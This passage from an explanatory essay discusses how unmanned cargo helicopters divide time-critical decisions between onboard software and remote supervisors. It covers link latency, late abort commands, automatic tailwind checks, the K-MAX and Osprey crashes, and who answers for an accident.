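For some failures, asking a remote supervisor would make an accident more likely. If the supervisor needs three seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, and the link takes one second each way, the aircraft receives a response after five seconds at best. An engine failure or a cloud of dust just above the ground leaves less time than that, so the software has to act first and report afterwards.

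A late command can also be dangerous. If the helicopter descends at 2 m/s, it drops 10 m during those five seconds. If a supervisor orders an abort because of something visible at 8 m, the helicopter will have landed by the time the order reaches it, and Marines may be walking towards it. The software should therefore ignore abort commands that arrive after the deadline. For this reason, Dorneich and colleagues put a countdown on their display showing how long the operator had left to call off the landing.

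Besides reacting faster, automation can catch simple things that people aboard miss. In April 2012 an Osprey crashed in Morocco after a pilot's error in a tailwind, killing two Marines. Breaking Defense reported that neither pilot had noticed the wind, but according to a commander's endorsement in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Class "A" Mishap* (2012), the pilot in command accepted a relatively strong tailwind. A computer can calculate the wind continuously by comparing airspeed with speed over the ground. At a ground speed of 60 mph, a 15 mph headwind gives an airspeed of 75 mph and a 15 mph tailwind gives 45 mph. A rule that stopped any approach with too strong a tailwind might have prevented the K-MAX crash before the load began to swing, even if no one at Camp Bastion noticed the wind.

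There is much less reason to leave people out of a decision when there are minutes to make it. Software can start an autorotation faster than any supervisor, but a supervisor may know things the software can't detect, such as that the people in the clearing are villagers waiting for the noise to stop, or that the platoon would rather wait an hour than reveal its position. Designers can give the software the decisions that must be made in seconds and leave people the ones that depend on such knowledge.

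This division also changes who should answer for a crash. If the software had two seconds to respond and the supervisor needed five, blaming the supervisor would be unfair, and investigators should examine the people who wrote the rule, tested it and approved the flight. They need a record of what the aircraft measured, what each person's screen displayed, when each command arrived and who had control at the time. When the K-MAX crashed, the laptop that collected its flight data was thrown out of the left cockpit window.
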